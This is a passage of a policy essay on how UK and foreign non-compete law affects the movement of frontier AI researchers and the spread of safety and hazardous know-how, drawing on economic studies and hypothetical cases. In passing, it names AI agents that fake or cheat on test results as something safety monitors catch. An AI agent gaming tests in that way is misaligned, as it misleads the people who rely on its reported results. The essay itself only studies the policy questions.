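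Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore checked the result against employment records from 30 states. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce non-competes. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation, but it is consistent with the results from Michigan and Hawaii.

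The three studies indicate that enforceable non-competes probably reduce movement between jobs. None of them measures whether knowledge spreads more slowly as a result, or whether companies discover less.

### Why protection might encourage research

Barnett and Sichelman's main argument is that a company will invest less in knowledge if its staff can immediately take that knowledge to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker distinguished training that is useful at only one firm from training that is useful at many. An employer has little reason to pay for the second kind if a rival can hire the trained worker. The employer also has no reason to believe a worker's promise to stay unless a non-compete makes it credible.

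Some argue that without a non-compete, a company may protect itself in ways that slow innovation. It may teach employees only skills they can't use elsewhere, or move money from research into activities that produce fewer secrets. It may also divide its staff into teams that know little about each other's work, as Apple is known for doing.

The last possibility matters for AI safety. Nadia can build a better monitor if she knows how her laboratory trained the agent she is monitoring, but the laboratory might not tell her if it expects her to join a rival. A non-compete could therefore improve the use of safety know-how inside a laboratory while slowing its spread to others.

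Barnett and Sichelman add that a non-compete doesn't have to stop a valuable move, because the new employer can pay the old one to waive it. This works best when the move mostly affects the two companies. If Nadia's move would mainly help hospital patients, the new employer might offer less than her work is worth to the patients, and her old laboratory might refuse.

They prefer the reasonableness test to a ban, which would block some useful clauses, or full enforcement, which would uphold some harmful ones. The test lets judges try to tell the two kinds apart. They expect non-competes to be most useful where research is expensive and products last for years, as in medicines, and least useful where products are cheap to develop and soon obsolete, as in much of the software industry. Frontier AI products are expensive to develop but soon obsolete, so it is unclear from this theory how useful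 non-competes would be in frontier AI.

### More research spending but fewer patents

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) is the best test of this argument so far. It uses a database that scores seven features of each state's law, such as which interests an employer may protect and whether judges may narrow an overly broad clause. The database records 73 changes between 1991 and 2014. About nine in ten came from court decisions, which are less likely than statutes to reflect local economic conditions because they usually begin with a dispute between one employer and one worker.

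For their main estimate, Johnson and colleagues compared 15 states that changed their law with 11 that never did. They followed each of the 15 from four years before its first change to ten years after. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patents by 16% to 18%, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The effect grew over the ten years. They left out California because its patenting was growing too fast for any other state to be a fair comparison. Adding California and two other excluded states made the effect slightly larger, if anything.

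The results support part of Barnett and Sichelman's argument. At publicly traded companies, stricter enforcement raised research spending, relative to assets, by about 10%. But the same companies obtained about 27% fewer patents, which suggests they discovered less.

Patents can fall without discoveries falling, because companies may patent less when non-competes protect their secrets, as Barnett and Sichelman had warned. Johnson and colleagues tested this explanation and found that patents also fell in medicines and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything because competitors can copy a product by studying it. That estimate was less certain. They also found that publicly traded companies barely changed how often they reported having valuable trade secrets. A switch from patents to secrecy probably explains some of the fall, but not most of it.

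It is less clear that slower movement of people caused the fall. Stricter enforcement reduced inventors' job changes by only about 3.5%, which seems a small cause for a 16% drop in patents. It also reduced the number of new businesses by about 3% and the jobs they created by 7%, so fewer start-ups may be part of the explanation. Patents fell most in the types of technology where mobility fell most, but a third factor could have affected both.

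Johnson and colleagues also tested the spread of knowledge more directly. If non-competes keep ideas from moving between companies, they should do the most damage to inventions that build on other companies' work. The number of patents that cited another American company did fall more than the number that did not. But over ten years the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and over the first five it was clearer but still not conclusive. So there is good evidence that strict enforcement reduces innovation, but weaker evidence that it does so by slowing the spread of knowledge.

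Johnson and colleagues compared types of technology across the whole country to check whether inventors had simply moved to other states and patented the same ideas there. Technologies concentrated in states that had tightened their law grew more slowly nationwide, which would not have happened if the inventions had only moved. In *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025) found that stricter enforcement in one state reduces pay and mobility there and also affects workers across its borders.

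Reinmuth and Rockall (*Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, 2023, last revised November 2025) used a different record of changes in state law and also found less innovation under stricter enforcement. The effect was largest for the most novel patents and the most innovative companies, which is evidence against the view that non-competes do the most good where research is most valuable.

These studies answer many of Barnett and Sichelman's complaints about earlier work, which often sorted states into two groups and put several in the wrong one. But they still measure how strict the law was, rather than which workers had signed a non-compete or which employers enforced one. The scores also depend on someone's judgement of how much each feature of the law matters. The claim that non-competes help innovation overall now looks doubtful, at least for the average American industry, though it could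 still be true of an unusual one.

### What carries over to AI safety?

Frontier AI could be that unusual industry. The CMA, which wants to restrict non-competes, accepts that the arguments for them are more likely to hold for some highly paid jobs. But the Michigan result for specialists suggests that a non-compete would hold back a frontier researcher more than an average inventor.

The larger problem is that the studies count job changes, patents and start-ups, none of which measures safety. Nadia's most useful knowledge may be that a certain warning sign does not work, which nobody would patent. A laboratory could also get more patents while its models became more dangerous.

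If non-competes slow the spread of all safety-relevant know-how, the public loses when protective know-how is delayed but may gain when hazardous know-how is delayed. The results are an average across all patents, so they can't show which effect is larger. The rise in research spending is also ambiguous, because a laboratory could use the extra money to make its models safer or more capable.

Some evidence suggests that non-competes are a poor way to contain hazardous know-how. In Michigan, they appear to have pushed some technical workers into other industries, where employers might have less experience handling such knowledge safely.

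### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-known example of safety researchers leaving one frontier laboratory to start another. A group of OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, after disagreements about OpenAI's direction. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy. Both companies were in San Francisco, and California law voids employee non-competes, so a non-compete could not have stopped them.

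People who think mobility spreads safety work can point to Anthropic's founders. Several had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback or on understanding what happens inside them, and they continued this work at Anthropic. In 2022 the company published a method for training a model to criticise and correct its own answers using written principles. In 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. They may have been following Anthropic's example, but governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies.

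People who worry about a race can point to the same founders. Some of them had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, and work out how performance improves as models get larger. They took that experience with them too. Anthropic has said it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a success. Since then, each company has had to consider what the other might release first.

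Both accounts can be true, because the same people had both kinds of knowledge. Whether the move made the world safer depends on what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed. They might have made the company more cautious, or they might have failed to persuade it and helped it build more capable models anyway.

A non-compete would probably have changed the timing more than the result. A twelve-month clause like those reported at DeepMind would have let the founders start by about the beginning of 2022. A non-solicitation clause might have mattered more, because they left as a group and some might have stayed if their colleagues had not been free to invite them.

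### Measuring the two effects separately

Zeki's figures record where people went but don't measure what changed when they arrived. To learn whether non-competes make AI safer, researchers would have to follow particular pieces of knowledge from one laboratory to another, using different measurements for the two kinds of know-how.

| | Protective know-how | Hazardous know-how |
|---|---|---|
| What to follow | A specific safety practice, such as a way of catching agents that fake test results | A specific dangerous capability, such as breaking into a standard test network |
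| How fast it spreads | Months from one laboratory's first use of the practice to each other laboratory's | Months until other developers' models have the capability, and how much computing power they needed |
| Whether the spread matters | Change in how often the new user's agents cheat on the same independent test | Number of developers who have the capability but whose safeguards fail an independent test |

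Researchers would then compare laboratories that had hired someone from the laboratory where the knowledge began with those that had not. This comparison would not be enough, because a laboratory that cares about monitoring will both hire people like Nadia and improve its monitors in other ways. It would help to also compare new hires who could start at once with similar ones who had to wait out a non-compete. If the practice reached the new employer months later in the second group, the clause probably caused much of the delay. If it arrived at the same time in both groups, the laboratory had probably learned of it from a paper or worked it out itself.

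The column for hazardous methods is harder to fill in. A public list of these methods and who has them would help people who want to do harm, so a government testing body would have to keep the data private and publish only totals. The data would also have to cover companies that do not compete with the original laboratory.

The effect of a change in the law on researchers' moves would be hard to measure because the numbers are small. If 100 researchers a year left London laboratories for competitors, an 11% increase, as in Hawaii, would mean 11 more moves a year, but chance alone could easily change the total by ten. A study would need several years of data, or more detailed records of what each person worked on before and after moving.

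The British government's promised legislation could provide a test, because the rules would change in London but not in California. Researchers would have to agree on a list of practices and capabilities, and begin measuring them, before the new rules took effect. Otherwise they could not tell whether knowledge had started to spread faster or had been spreading that fast all along.

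## Why are some governments replacing the test with bans and time limits?

The main argument for replacing the reasonableness test with a fixed rule is that judges can reject an unreasonable non-compete only if somebody brings it to court, and hardly anybody does. In November 2025 the UK's Department for Business and Trade estimated in a working paper that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically for around six months. People whose clauses never reach a judge have to guess what one would decide, and many guess wrongly or can't afford to rely on their guess.

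### Obeying a clause that no court would enforce

In England the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so even a worker with a strong case takes a risk by moving. Suppose a rival salon offers a hairdresser £2,000 a year more, and her lawyer is 95% sure a court would reject her non-compete. If losing would cost her £60,000, the 5% risk has an expected cost of £3,000, which is more than a year's raise. She might sensibly stay, and the clause would have kept her from moving without her employer spending anything.

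The law firm Macfarlanes accepts in *Shorter smarter or scrapped noncompetes at a crossroads* that cost may deter junior workers, but points out that the employer usually has to start the case, which is expensive, and that an injunction loses value with every week of delay. This is a fair point about senior staff who have already left, but it doesn't help the hairdresser, whose employer never has to decide whether to sue because she never resigns. In a YouGov survey cited in the working paper, about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a non-compete.

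The best-known evidence on this comes from a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara. They found that 18% had a non-compete at the time and 38% had signed one at some point. The clauses were also common in states that do not enforce them. Only about 10% of workers with a non-compete had negotiated over it, and about a third had first seen it after accepting the job.

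*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020) found that about 40% of workers with a non-compete who had turned down a competitor's offer said the clause was a factor, and that the share was similar in states whose courts would not have enforced it. Workers who expected a lawsuit were more likely to give this reason. Prescott and Starr later found that about 70% of workers with an unenforceable non-compete believed it was enforceable. Telling them it was not changed their beliefs, but the clause still influenced whether they would take a new job.

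Some survey respondents may blame a contract for a decision they made for other reasons, and companies that use unenforceable clauses may differ from those that don't. But the results are hard to explain if workers respond only to what a court would enforce. They also suggest that a ban will achieve less if employers can leave the banned clauses in their contracts.

Frontier researchers are less likely to be misinformed, because they or their next employer can pay for advice. Waiting six months for a job that pays £400,000 a year would cost Ruth £200,000, so it might be worth going to court despite a 30% chance of losing £300,000 in legal costs, an expected cost of £90,000. Yet no court appears to have ruled publicly on a DeepMind non-compete, although its staff have complained about the clauses for years. Delay may explain this better than ignorance, since a lawsuit can last as long as the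 ban.

### How Britain came to promise a law

British ministers used to defend the test. After a review that began in 2016, the government called restraints of this kind "a valuable and necessary tool", according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. In 2020 it consulted on a ban and on making employers pay workers during the restraint. In May 2023 it promised a three-month limit but never legislated. The present government reopened the question in the 2025 working paper, without the proposal for compulsory pay. It suggested a time limit, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, or a ban below that salary combined with a time limit for people who earn more.

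In February 2026 the CMA backed combining a ban for lower-paid workers with a time limit for higher-paid ones. It thought a time limit alone would do little for people who can't go without pay, since 48% of British families have less than £1,500 in savings. It did not support a complete ban because highly paid workers can bargain over their contracts and manage a few months without income. The evidence that they can bargain is thin. In a government survey, 90% of employees who knew about their non-compete before signing did not negotiate over it, and 51% said the employer had presented it as non-negotiable. Those figures cover employees at all levels, so a sought-after researcher may be better able to negotiate.

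The CMA could not solve the problem alone, because non-competes don't generally break competition law, as its chief executive acknowledged in a speech quoted in Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*.

AI companies then made the issue more urgent. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the founders' open letter in September came from Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff. According to Koopman, the signatories warned that companies would find other ways to stop people leaving if the government dealt only with non-competes.

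On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a conference in Manchester that non-competes had "gone too far" and become a "drag on innovation". He promised a law to stop them preventing promising start-ups and growing firms from hiring. The speech gave no timetable and did not say what form the law would take (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Read narrowly, the promise would let Ruth join a start-up but not OpenAI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would also look at other restrictions, such as long notice periods.

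Banks, hedge funds and consultancies asked the government to adjust the law instead of abolishing non-competes. TheCityUK, which represents large financial firms, opposed a "one size fits all" approach and said the changes must not undermine the industry. According to Ward-Brennan, lawyers for City employers argued that non-competes stop key people from quickly taking client relationships and business strategy to a rival, and that the courts already reject unreasonable clauses. The first argument has some force for trading firms, as the Dare case showed, but the second depends on workers going to court.

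According to *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), the government confirmed in the autumn Budget that it will legislate on non-competes across the whole economy and publish the details early in 2027. Ministers said the law would focus on "workers", which probably excludes partners who own a share of their firm. They have not yet publicly chosen between a ban and a time limit.

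### What each option would mean for Ruth

Ruth has a salary of £150,000, another £250,000 a year in shares, three months of garden leave and a six-month non-compete. The table assumes that the new law would apply to her existing contract, that her laboratory has more than 250 employees, and that a clause longer than the legal limit would be shortened. The law might instead make such a clause void.

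| Option | Effect on her non-compete | When she could join the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Six months, if reasonable | 1 October |
| Three-month limit | Three months, if reasonable | 1 July |
| Three months at companies with more than 250 employees, six months at smaller ones | Three months, if reasonable | 1 July |
| Complete ban | Unenforceable | 1 April |
| Ban below a salary of £125,140 | Six months, if reasonable | 1 October |
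| Ban below that salary, three-month limit above it | Three months, if reasonable | 1 July |

A ban limited to lower salaries would not help Ruth, and the government recognises that it would exclude the highly skilled workers ministers most want to help. One possible threshold is £125,140, where the top rate of income tax begins. With any threshold, the government would also have to decide what counts as pay. At £125,140, the ban would protect a junior engineer with a salary of £110,000 and £100,000 in shares only if the shares didn't count.

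The limit based on company size is meant to help start-ups, but headcount is a poor measure of an AI company's power. A company with 200 staff and several billion pounds of investment could keep its researchers from joining competitors for six months, yet hire Google's researchers after three.

Employers and workers may treat any time limit as the normal length. The government says it would need to make clear that a clause within the limit must still be reasonable. It also suspects that hardly anyone would go to court over a clause of one to three months, so people might just obey it. For Ruth, that would still be better than six months.

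More importantly, she might not be free on the dates in the table. After a ban, her laboratory could still keep her away until 1 October with nine months of garden leave, which would cost it £75,000 more in salary. *City leaders weigh employment policy alternatives to non-competes* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that City firms were already considering alternatives before the Prime Minister's speech. The CMA cites a survey in which 62% of businesses that used non-competes also used garden leave, other restraints or both.

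The government counts this switch as a possible benefit, because garden leave is paid. Employers also can't lengthen an existing notice period without the worker's agreement, and a long one can be inconvenient if it also applies when they want to dismiss someone. Judges don't always enforce the full period either. In GFI Group v Eaglestone (1994), the High Court held a broker to 13 weeks of a 20-week notice period. But longer garden leave would make the start-ups wait just as long.

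The laboratory could also use Ruth's shares to discourage her from joining a rival. The working paper mentions that employers might take deferred pay away from people who join a competitor. If Ruth would lose £250,000 in shares by joining a rival within a year, that could discourage her more than six months without pay, unless the rival replaced the shares. A law that covers only non-competes in employment contracts might not apply to such a term. The government has asked whether the new rules should also cover other restraints and other kinds of workplace contract. For AI researchers, the answer could matter as much as whether non-competes are limited to three months or banned.

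### Rules in other countries

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. It makes exceptions for people who sell a business or their share in one, and for partners and members of certain companies when they leave or the business breaks up. A researcher who sells her AI start-up can therefore be bound by a non-compete, but one who is only an employee can't be, however senior.

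Since January 2024 California has also tried to deal with void non-competes that still deter workers from changing jobs. It is now unlawful to include one in an employment contract, and a worker can sue over it and recover legal fees. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to write to current and recent staff to tell them that their old clauses were void. The state says its ban applies wherever the contract was signed, but an English court would not have to accept that. If Ruth moved to San Francisco while her non-compete was still running, her old laboratory could still sue her in London.

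Garden leave is also less of a problem in California, because most employees there can resign without notice. In Britain, three months' notice is normal for senior staff, so a ban might not free researchers to the same extent.

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, issued a rule that would have prohibited almost all new non-competes nationwide and cancelled most existing ones. The rule exempted non-competes agreed as part of the sale of a business, and let employers keep existing ones for senior executives who made company policy and earned at least $151,164 a year. Most frontier researchers earn more than that but don't make company policy, so the ban would have covered them.

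The US Federal Trade Commission's rule banning non-competes never took effect. On 20 August 2024, two weeks before it was due to begin, a federal judge in Texas set it aside, ruling that the Commission had no power to make it and had not justified such a broad ban. In September 2025, under new leadership, the Commission voted to drop its appeals and said it would pursue individual employers instead, beginning with a pet cremation company that had imposed non-competes on almost all its staff. The federal government thus returned to deciding case by case, mainly because of a dispute about who may make such a rule, which would not arise if the UK Parliament legislated.

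Ontario has barred employers from making new non-competes with most employees since 25 October 2021. The ban exempts executives and people who sell a business and then work for the buyer. The statute defines executives by a list of titles, such as chief executive and chief financial officer, plus "any other chief executive position". A laboratory in Toronto could not use a non-compete for an ordinary researcher. It might try one for a "chief scientist", and a court would then have to decide whether the title reflected a real executive job.

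Australia's government released a draft law on 7 September 2026 that would ban non-competes for people earning less than A$190,100 a year, according to *Transcript* (Leigh, 2026), an interview with the minister responsible. Gupta explains in *Non-compete clauses are on the way out. What replaces them?* that the law would affect more than three million employees and also deal with clauses against recruiting former colleagues. Most frontier researchers would earn too much to benefit. The evidence for such bans also comes largely from lower-paid workers. After Austria adopted one in 2006, more of the workers it covered moved to better-paying jobs.

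Florida has moved the other way, with a 2025 law that lets employers use non-competes of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. The employer must tell the worker in writing that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least seven days to consider the offer. If the agreement meets the law's conditions, a court must grant an injunction unless the worker or her new employer proves one of a few defences by clear and convincing evidence. This reverses the burden of proof, which English judges have placed on employers since Mitchel v Reynolds.

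Florida's law gives both sides certainty, but its terms suit AI badly. If the value of a training secret halves every eight months, less than 2% is left after four years. For most of a four-year ban, a researcher could be kept from competing work to protect a secret worth almost nothing. The law requires her old employer to pay her during garden leave, but not during a non-compete.

China allows non-competes of up to two years, but only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay monthly compensation. If the contract doesn't set an amount, courts generally award 30% of the worker's previous average pay. If the employer fails to pay for three months, the worker can ask a court to end the restraint. A rich laboratory can easily afford the 30%, and a researcher who breaks the agreement may owe a large sum fixed in the contract.

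### A fixed rule or a flexible test for frontier researchers?

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that a precise rule takes more work to design but less to apply, so it makes most sense when the same situation arises often. Britain has five million non-competes, which is a good reason for a rule. Frontier researchers are a much smaller group, and their situations differ more, since a release plan goes out of date much sooner than a training recipe. If the only aim were to fit the law to the facts, the flexible test would suit them better.

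The reasonableness test harms researchers mainly by leaving them and their next employers unsure, before anyone resigns, whether a clause will be enforced. The CMA's combined approach would reduce this uncertainty by capping how long a clause can last, while still letting a judge reject a three-month clause that protects no legitimate interest.

A three-month limit would sometimes be too short, since some secrets stay valuable for a year. But a laboratory could then offer the researcher paid garden leave if it thought keeping her away was worth her salary. That seems a reasonable expense for employers this rich.

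Other people would bear some of the burden, though. A non-compete would let Ruth work for a government testing body and Nadia build monitors for a hospital, but garden leave would not. A law that shortened non-competes and ignored garden leave could therefore slow the spread of protective know-how. Parliament could avoid this by setting one limit for the two periods combined, or by letting people on garden leave take jobs that don't compete with their employer. Either change would also address the founders' warning.

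The flexible test has only a limited advantage over a fixed limit in containing hazardous know-how. A fixed limit would release a researcher who knows a dangerous training method on the same day as one who knows how to build a monitor. But judges applying the present test also consider the employer's commercial interest, and few would uphold a ban of more than a year. If a method will remain dangerous for five years, shortening the ban from twelve months to three gives up nine months of protection that was already weak, because the ban never applied to employers outside the industry.

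The loss from a ban or time limit would be greater when a short delay is enough to remove the danger. A laboratory that learns of a serious weakness in several companies' models might need four months to help them fix it, but a non-compete limited to three months would expire first. Even then, it would be odd to keep a researcher away from competitors, since they may be the companies that need to know about the weakness.

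## Could a reasonableness test govern clauses meant to contain dangerous knowledge?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use non-competes, or to exempt researchers from them, mainly to make AI safer. Some writers have come close by asking how to stop people from taking important technical knowledge to a rival or to another country.

### The nearest proposals

The most direct defence of non-competes on public grounds is *Noncompete Agreements, Innovation, and National Security*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published while the Federal Trade Commission's ban was still a proposal. It argues that non-competes complement export controls because they stop foreign companies from poaching American staff, and points out that by the time a company sues over a trade secret, the secret is already out. That matters even more for hazardous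 know-how, because damages can't undo an attack the way they can make up for a lost sale.

The main example in CSIS, the semiconductor industry, does little to support the argument. China hired several hundred experienced engineers from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, even though Taiwan allows non-competes of up to two years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for much stronger restrictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He wanted AI researchers to have security clearances, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He feared that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to someone who had all the secrets in their head. He didn't mention non-competes, but he admired trading firms for keeping secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Those firms often make leavers wait a year before joining a competitor,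 as Dare and G-Research did. Aschenbrenner also thought that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. If so, a laboratory that binds all its researchers binds far more people than it needs to.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a laboratory that stops developing more capable models because they have become too dangerous. The researchers who had been building them might leave and speed up the laboratory's rivals. The post suggests offering them other projects or even several years of paid time off, which they could decline if they preferred to join a rival. One commenter objected that the laboratory would be spending its savings to keep people idle while newcomers learned the same skills.

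None of these proposals includes a way for a judge to distinguish a researcher whose move would be dangerous from one whose move would make another laboratory safer.

### Three researchers with the same clause

Suppose Nadia, Owen and Elena work for the same London laboratory. Each has promised that for six months after leaving, they will not work for a competing laboratory on any problem they worked on in their last year. Courts are most likely to enforce narrow clauses like this one.

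Nadia does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and she wants to build monitors at another laboratory. A judge could well enforce a six-month non-compete clause against her. Her employer has a legitimate interest if its monitoring methods are valuable and unpublished. The clause is narrow, but it covers exactly the job in which her knowledge would do the most good. Six months is probably reasonable unless her employer is about to publish the methods. She would suffer some hardship, though she could build monitors for a hospital in the meantime. To defeat the clause on public interest grounds, she would have to prove that people outside the contract need her specifically, which is very difficult.

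Researchers do make moves like hers. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). He worked in California, so a non-compete couldn't have delayed him. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind to work on safety and security at Anthropic and planned to stay there for a year, so a twelve-month ban would have lasted as long as his planned stay.

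Owen leads the team that trains the laboratory's largest model, and a rival has hired him to do the same. His employer's interest is strong because he knows its training recipes, failed experiments and release plans. The "problem" he worked on includes nearly everything about training a model, so the clause would keep him out of most frontier research. A judge might accept that, since his knowledge is just as broad. A six-month restriction would be easy to defend, and a one-year restriction might be. Owen would lose an important part of his career, but he is rich and the rival will probably wait for him.

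Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal for Noam Shazeer and part of his Character.ai team before he left for OpenAI. The price gives an idea of what such a person can be worth.

The public interest in Owen's case is unclear. His move could give customers better models sooner, which is a benefit under competition law, though someone who fears a race between laboratories would see it as a harm. The move might also improve safety if the rival is more careful than his old employer, but a judge has no legal basis for ranking laboratories by how careful they are. A court would probably uphold the clause for purely commercial reasons.

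Elena is a biologist who tests whether the laboratory's models could help someone carry out a biological attack, and she knows how one of them could. She accepts a job at a start-up in another country that uses AI to design medicines.

Her employer can't use the clause against her because the start-up doesn't compete with it. A clause that covered any company using AI in biology would apply, but it would also keep her out of medical research that poses no danger, and a court would almost certainly reject it. Her knowledge has little commercial value, so her employer would struggle to justify even a short ban as protection for its business. The danger could last for years, but several years away from biology might end her career. The earlier cases on the public interest also indicate that danger to the public can't make a clause enforceable if it is wider than the employer needs.

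The present test would therefore probably hold back Nadia and Owen but let Elena go, although her knowledge is the most dangerous.

### The limits of a private promise

Better drafting would not solve this, because the laboratory controls the clause and has no duty to use it for the public's benefit. It could release Elena in exchange for a licensing deal with the start-up. It could also unintentionally lose the right to enforce the clause by seriously breaching her employment contract. If it went bankrupt, the people winding it up would owe their main duty to its creditors.

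A non-compete also covers the wrong recipients of dangerous knowledge. It restricts work for competitors, and a terrorist group or a foreign weapons programme doesn't compete with an AI laboratory. Even if the clause covered such groups, it might expire while the knowledge was still dangerous.

These problems are worse if Elena takes a job abroad. An English judge can order her not to start work there, but courts in that country may refuse to enforce the order. If she has already moved and has no property in England, the laboratory can do little to make her obey. Her confidentiality agreement would still apply at any new employer, but it would be just as hard to enforce abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that such agreements may limit the disclosure of specific information but don't stop expertise and general methods from spreading as researchers change jobs.

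Knowledge can also escape without anyone changing jobs, and a non-compete does not prevent this. In April 2026, Helen Toner (2026), a specialist in AI and national security, told a US Senate committee that Chinese companies could obtain American AI secrets through hacking and disloyal insiders. They could also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

### Public rules for similar risks

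If the public bears most of the danger, a public authority is better placed to decide on the restriction. In earlier testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Toner said the US government has a "critical national security interest" in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies.

| Rule | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Pay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
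| US limits on former intelligence officers | People who held sensitive intelligence posts | 30 months for most foreign governments; for life for a few | None | Congress set the limits; officials can grant exceptions |
| US export rules on knowledge | Anyone who passes controlled technology to a foreign national | As long as the government controls the technology | None required, but the foreign employee may keep the job | Mainly the Commerce Department |
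| Research programme for former Soviet weapons scientists | Nobody; scientists chose to apply | The length of each project | Grants for civilian research | The governments that funded and hosted it |
| China's draft controls of October 2026 | Exporters of listed technologies | As long as the technology stays on the list | None | Two Chinese ministries |

The American intelligence rule is the closest to a public non-compete. Congress passed it in 2022, after former US intelligence staff had helped the United Arab Emirates hack phones and computers. It bars people who leave sensitive posts from working for a foreign government, or a company it controls, for 30 months. The ban is permanent for a few countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Breaking either ban is a crime. Unlike a non-compete, the rule depends on who would receive the knowledge, not on whether the new employer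 is a commercial rival. But it wouldn't cover an independent start-up like Elena's, even if she had worked for an intelligence agency.

Whether export rules apply depends on the knowledge itself. As Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains, American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. The employer may need a licence for each such employee and must keep them away from the controlled work until it arrives. This could particularly affect people like Elena, because testing whether a model can help with a weapon may itself produce controlled information.

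A rule of this kind can also affect many people who pose no danger. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security recommends matching the checks to the job instead, with a light check for most employees, a closer one for those who run biological or cyber tests, and the strictest for the few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards. That would be more sensible than judging people mainly by nationality, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misuse what they know.

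After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists went unpaid, and Western governments feared the scientists would sell their skills. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan, paid them to do peaceful research. In 2005, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber reported that about one in five of the 602 Russian scientists they surveyed would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it.

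People don't always act as they say they will in surveys, and such programmes can pay the wrong people. In 2007, US government auditors reviewed projects in a related American programme and found that more than half of the scientists in them had never claimed any weapons experience. Elena is also much better paid than a Russian physicist was in 1994. Still, a grant to work on vaccines would let her use her skills, which a year of garden leave would not.

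On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The draft would bar exporters from sending abroad the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve national defence. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes transferring a technology from letting foreigners use it as a service, and leaves some services outside the controls. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared. But export control usually doesn't mean a ban, according to a consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes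 New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The ministry calls the change routine and says it does not target any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The draft controls technologies and would not, by itself, restrict where a researcher can work. China restricts researchers separately. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that some AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Researchers can read the terms of a non-compete in their contracts, but the criteria for these travel restrictions are unclear, according to Fortune (2026). They may not know whether the restrictions apply to them until they try to leave.

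### Could the laboratories agree not to hire each other's staff?

Suppose five laboratories agreed not to hire each other's biological testers. They could do this without changing any employment contract, and Elena might never hear of it. She would have neither agreed to the restriction nor received anything for it, and no judge would have asked whether it was reasonable.

According to Slaughter and May, competition authorities in the EU and the UK regard such no-hire agreements as among the most serious breaches of competition law. They usually presume that the agreement is unlawful, even without proof of harm. In June 2025, the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included a no-hire agreement. But in a case about Portuguese football clubs that had agreed not to hire certain players during the Covid pandemic, the EU's highest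 court accepted that the unusual circumstances might justify treating the agreement less strictly.

Laboratories could argue that a risk of biological attack is just as exceptional. The authorities usually answer that the companies could have protected themselves in a less restrictive way, such as a lawful non-compete with each employee. Slaughter and May point out that this answer would weaken if the UK banned non-competes. A ban could therefore make agreements between employers easier to defend. That would leave workers worse off, because employees can read their own contracts but not a private understanding between two companies.

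American law is no more favorable to such clauses. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat plainly anti-competitive agreements as illegal without further inquiry and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. In 2010, the Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four other technology companies of agreeing not to approach each other's staff. Four of the companies later paid employees $415 million to settle a lawsuit.

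Safety would be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court said the association could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A laboratory that said competition for testers was too dangerous would be making much the same claim.

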